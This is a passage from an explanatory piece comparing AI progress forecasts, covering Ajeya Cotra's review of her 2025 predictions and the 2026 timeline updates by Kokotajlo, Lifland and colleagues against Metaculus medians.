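Todd didn't score Metaculus's AGI questions, and the direction of the error depends on the period. In December 2024 Ajeya Cotra made forecasts for the end of 2025, which she later reviewed on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark but underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, which reached an annual rate of $30.5 billion rather than the $17 billion she expected.

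### What the 2020 forecasters expect now

Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was late 2034 in August 2020, and he now expects most of the important steps within about a year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in August 2026.

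In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. On 10 November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo and all his co-authors now thought it likely in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main reason was an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. The forecasters, both dates and the cause of this revision are all on record, unlike those of the Metaculus fall in 2020.

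Kokotajlo's recent forecasts have been good, but they tend to put developments too early. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, their scenario of rapid AI development. By July they put the figure at about 75%.

His agreement with Metaculus is also less reassuring than it might seem, because the strong question's page lists the November post among its key factors. But the post can't explain most of the 2026 fall in the median, which had already reached November 2030 before the post appeared.

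Cotra was more cautious about the near future. In her forecasts for 2026, she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year and a 5% chance of AI that beats the best human expert in every field. She thought it most likely that "nothing too crazy" would happen by then.
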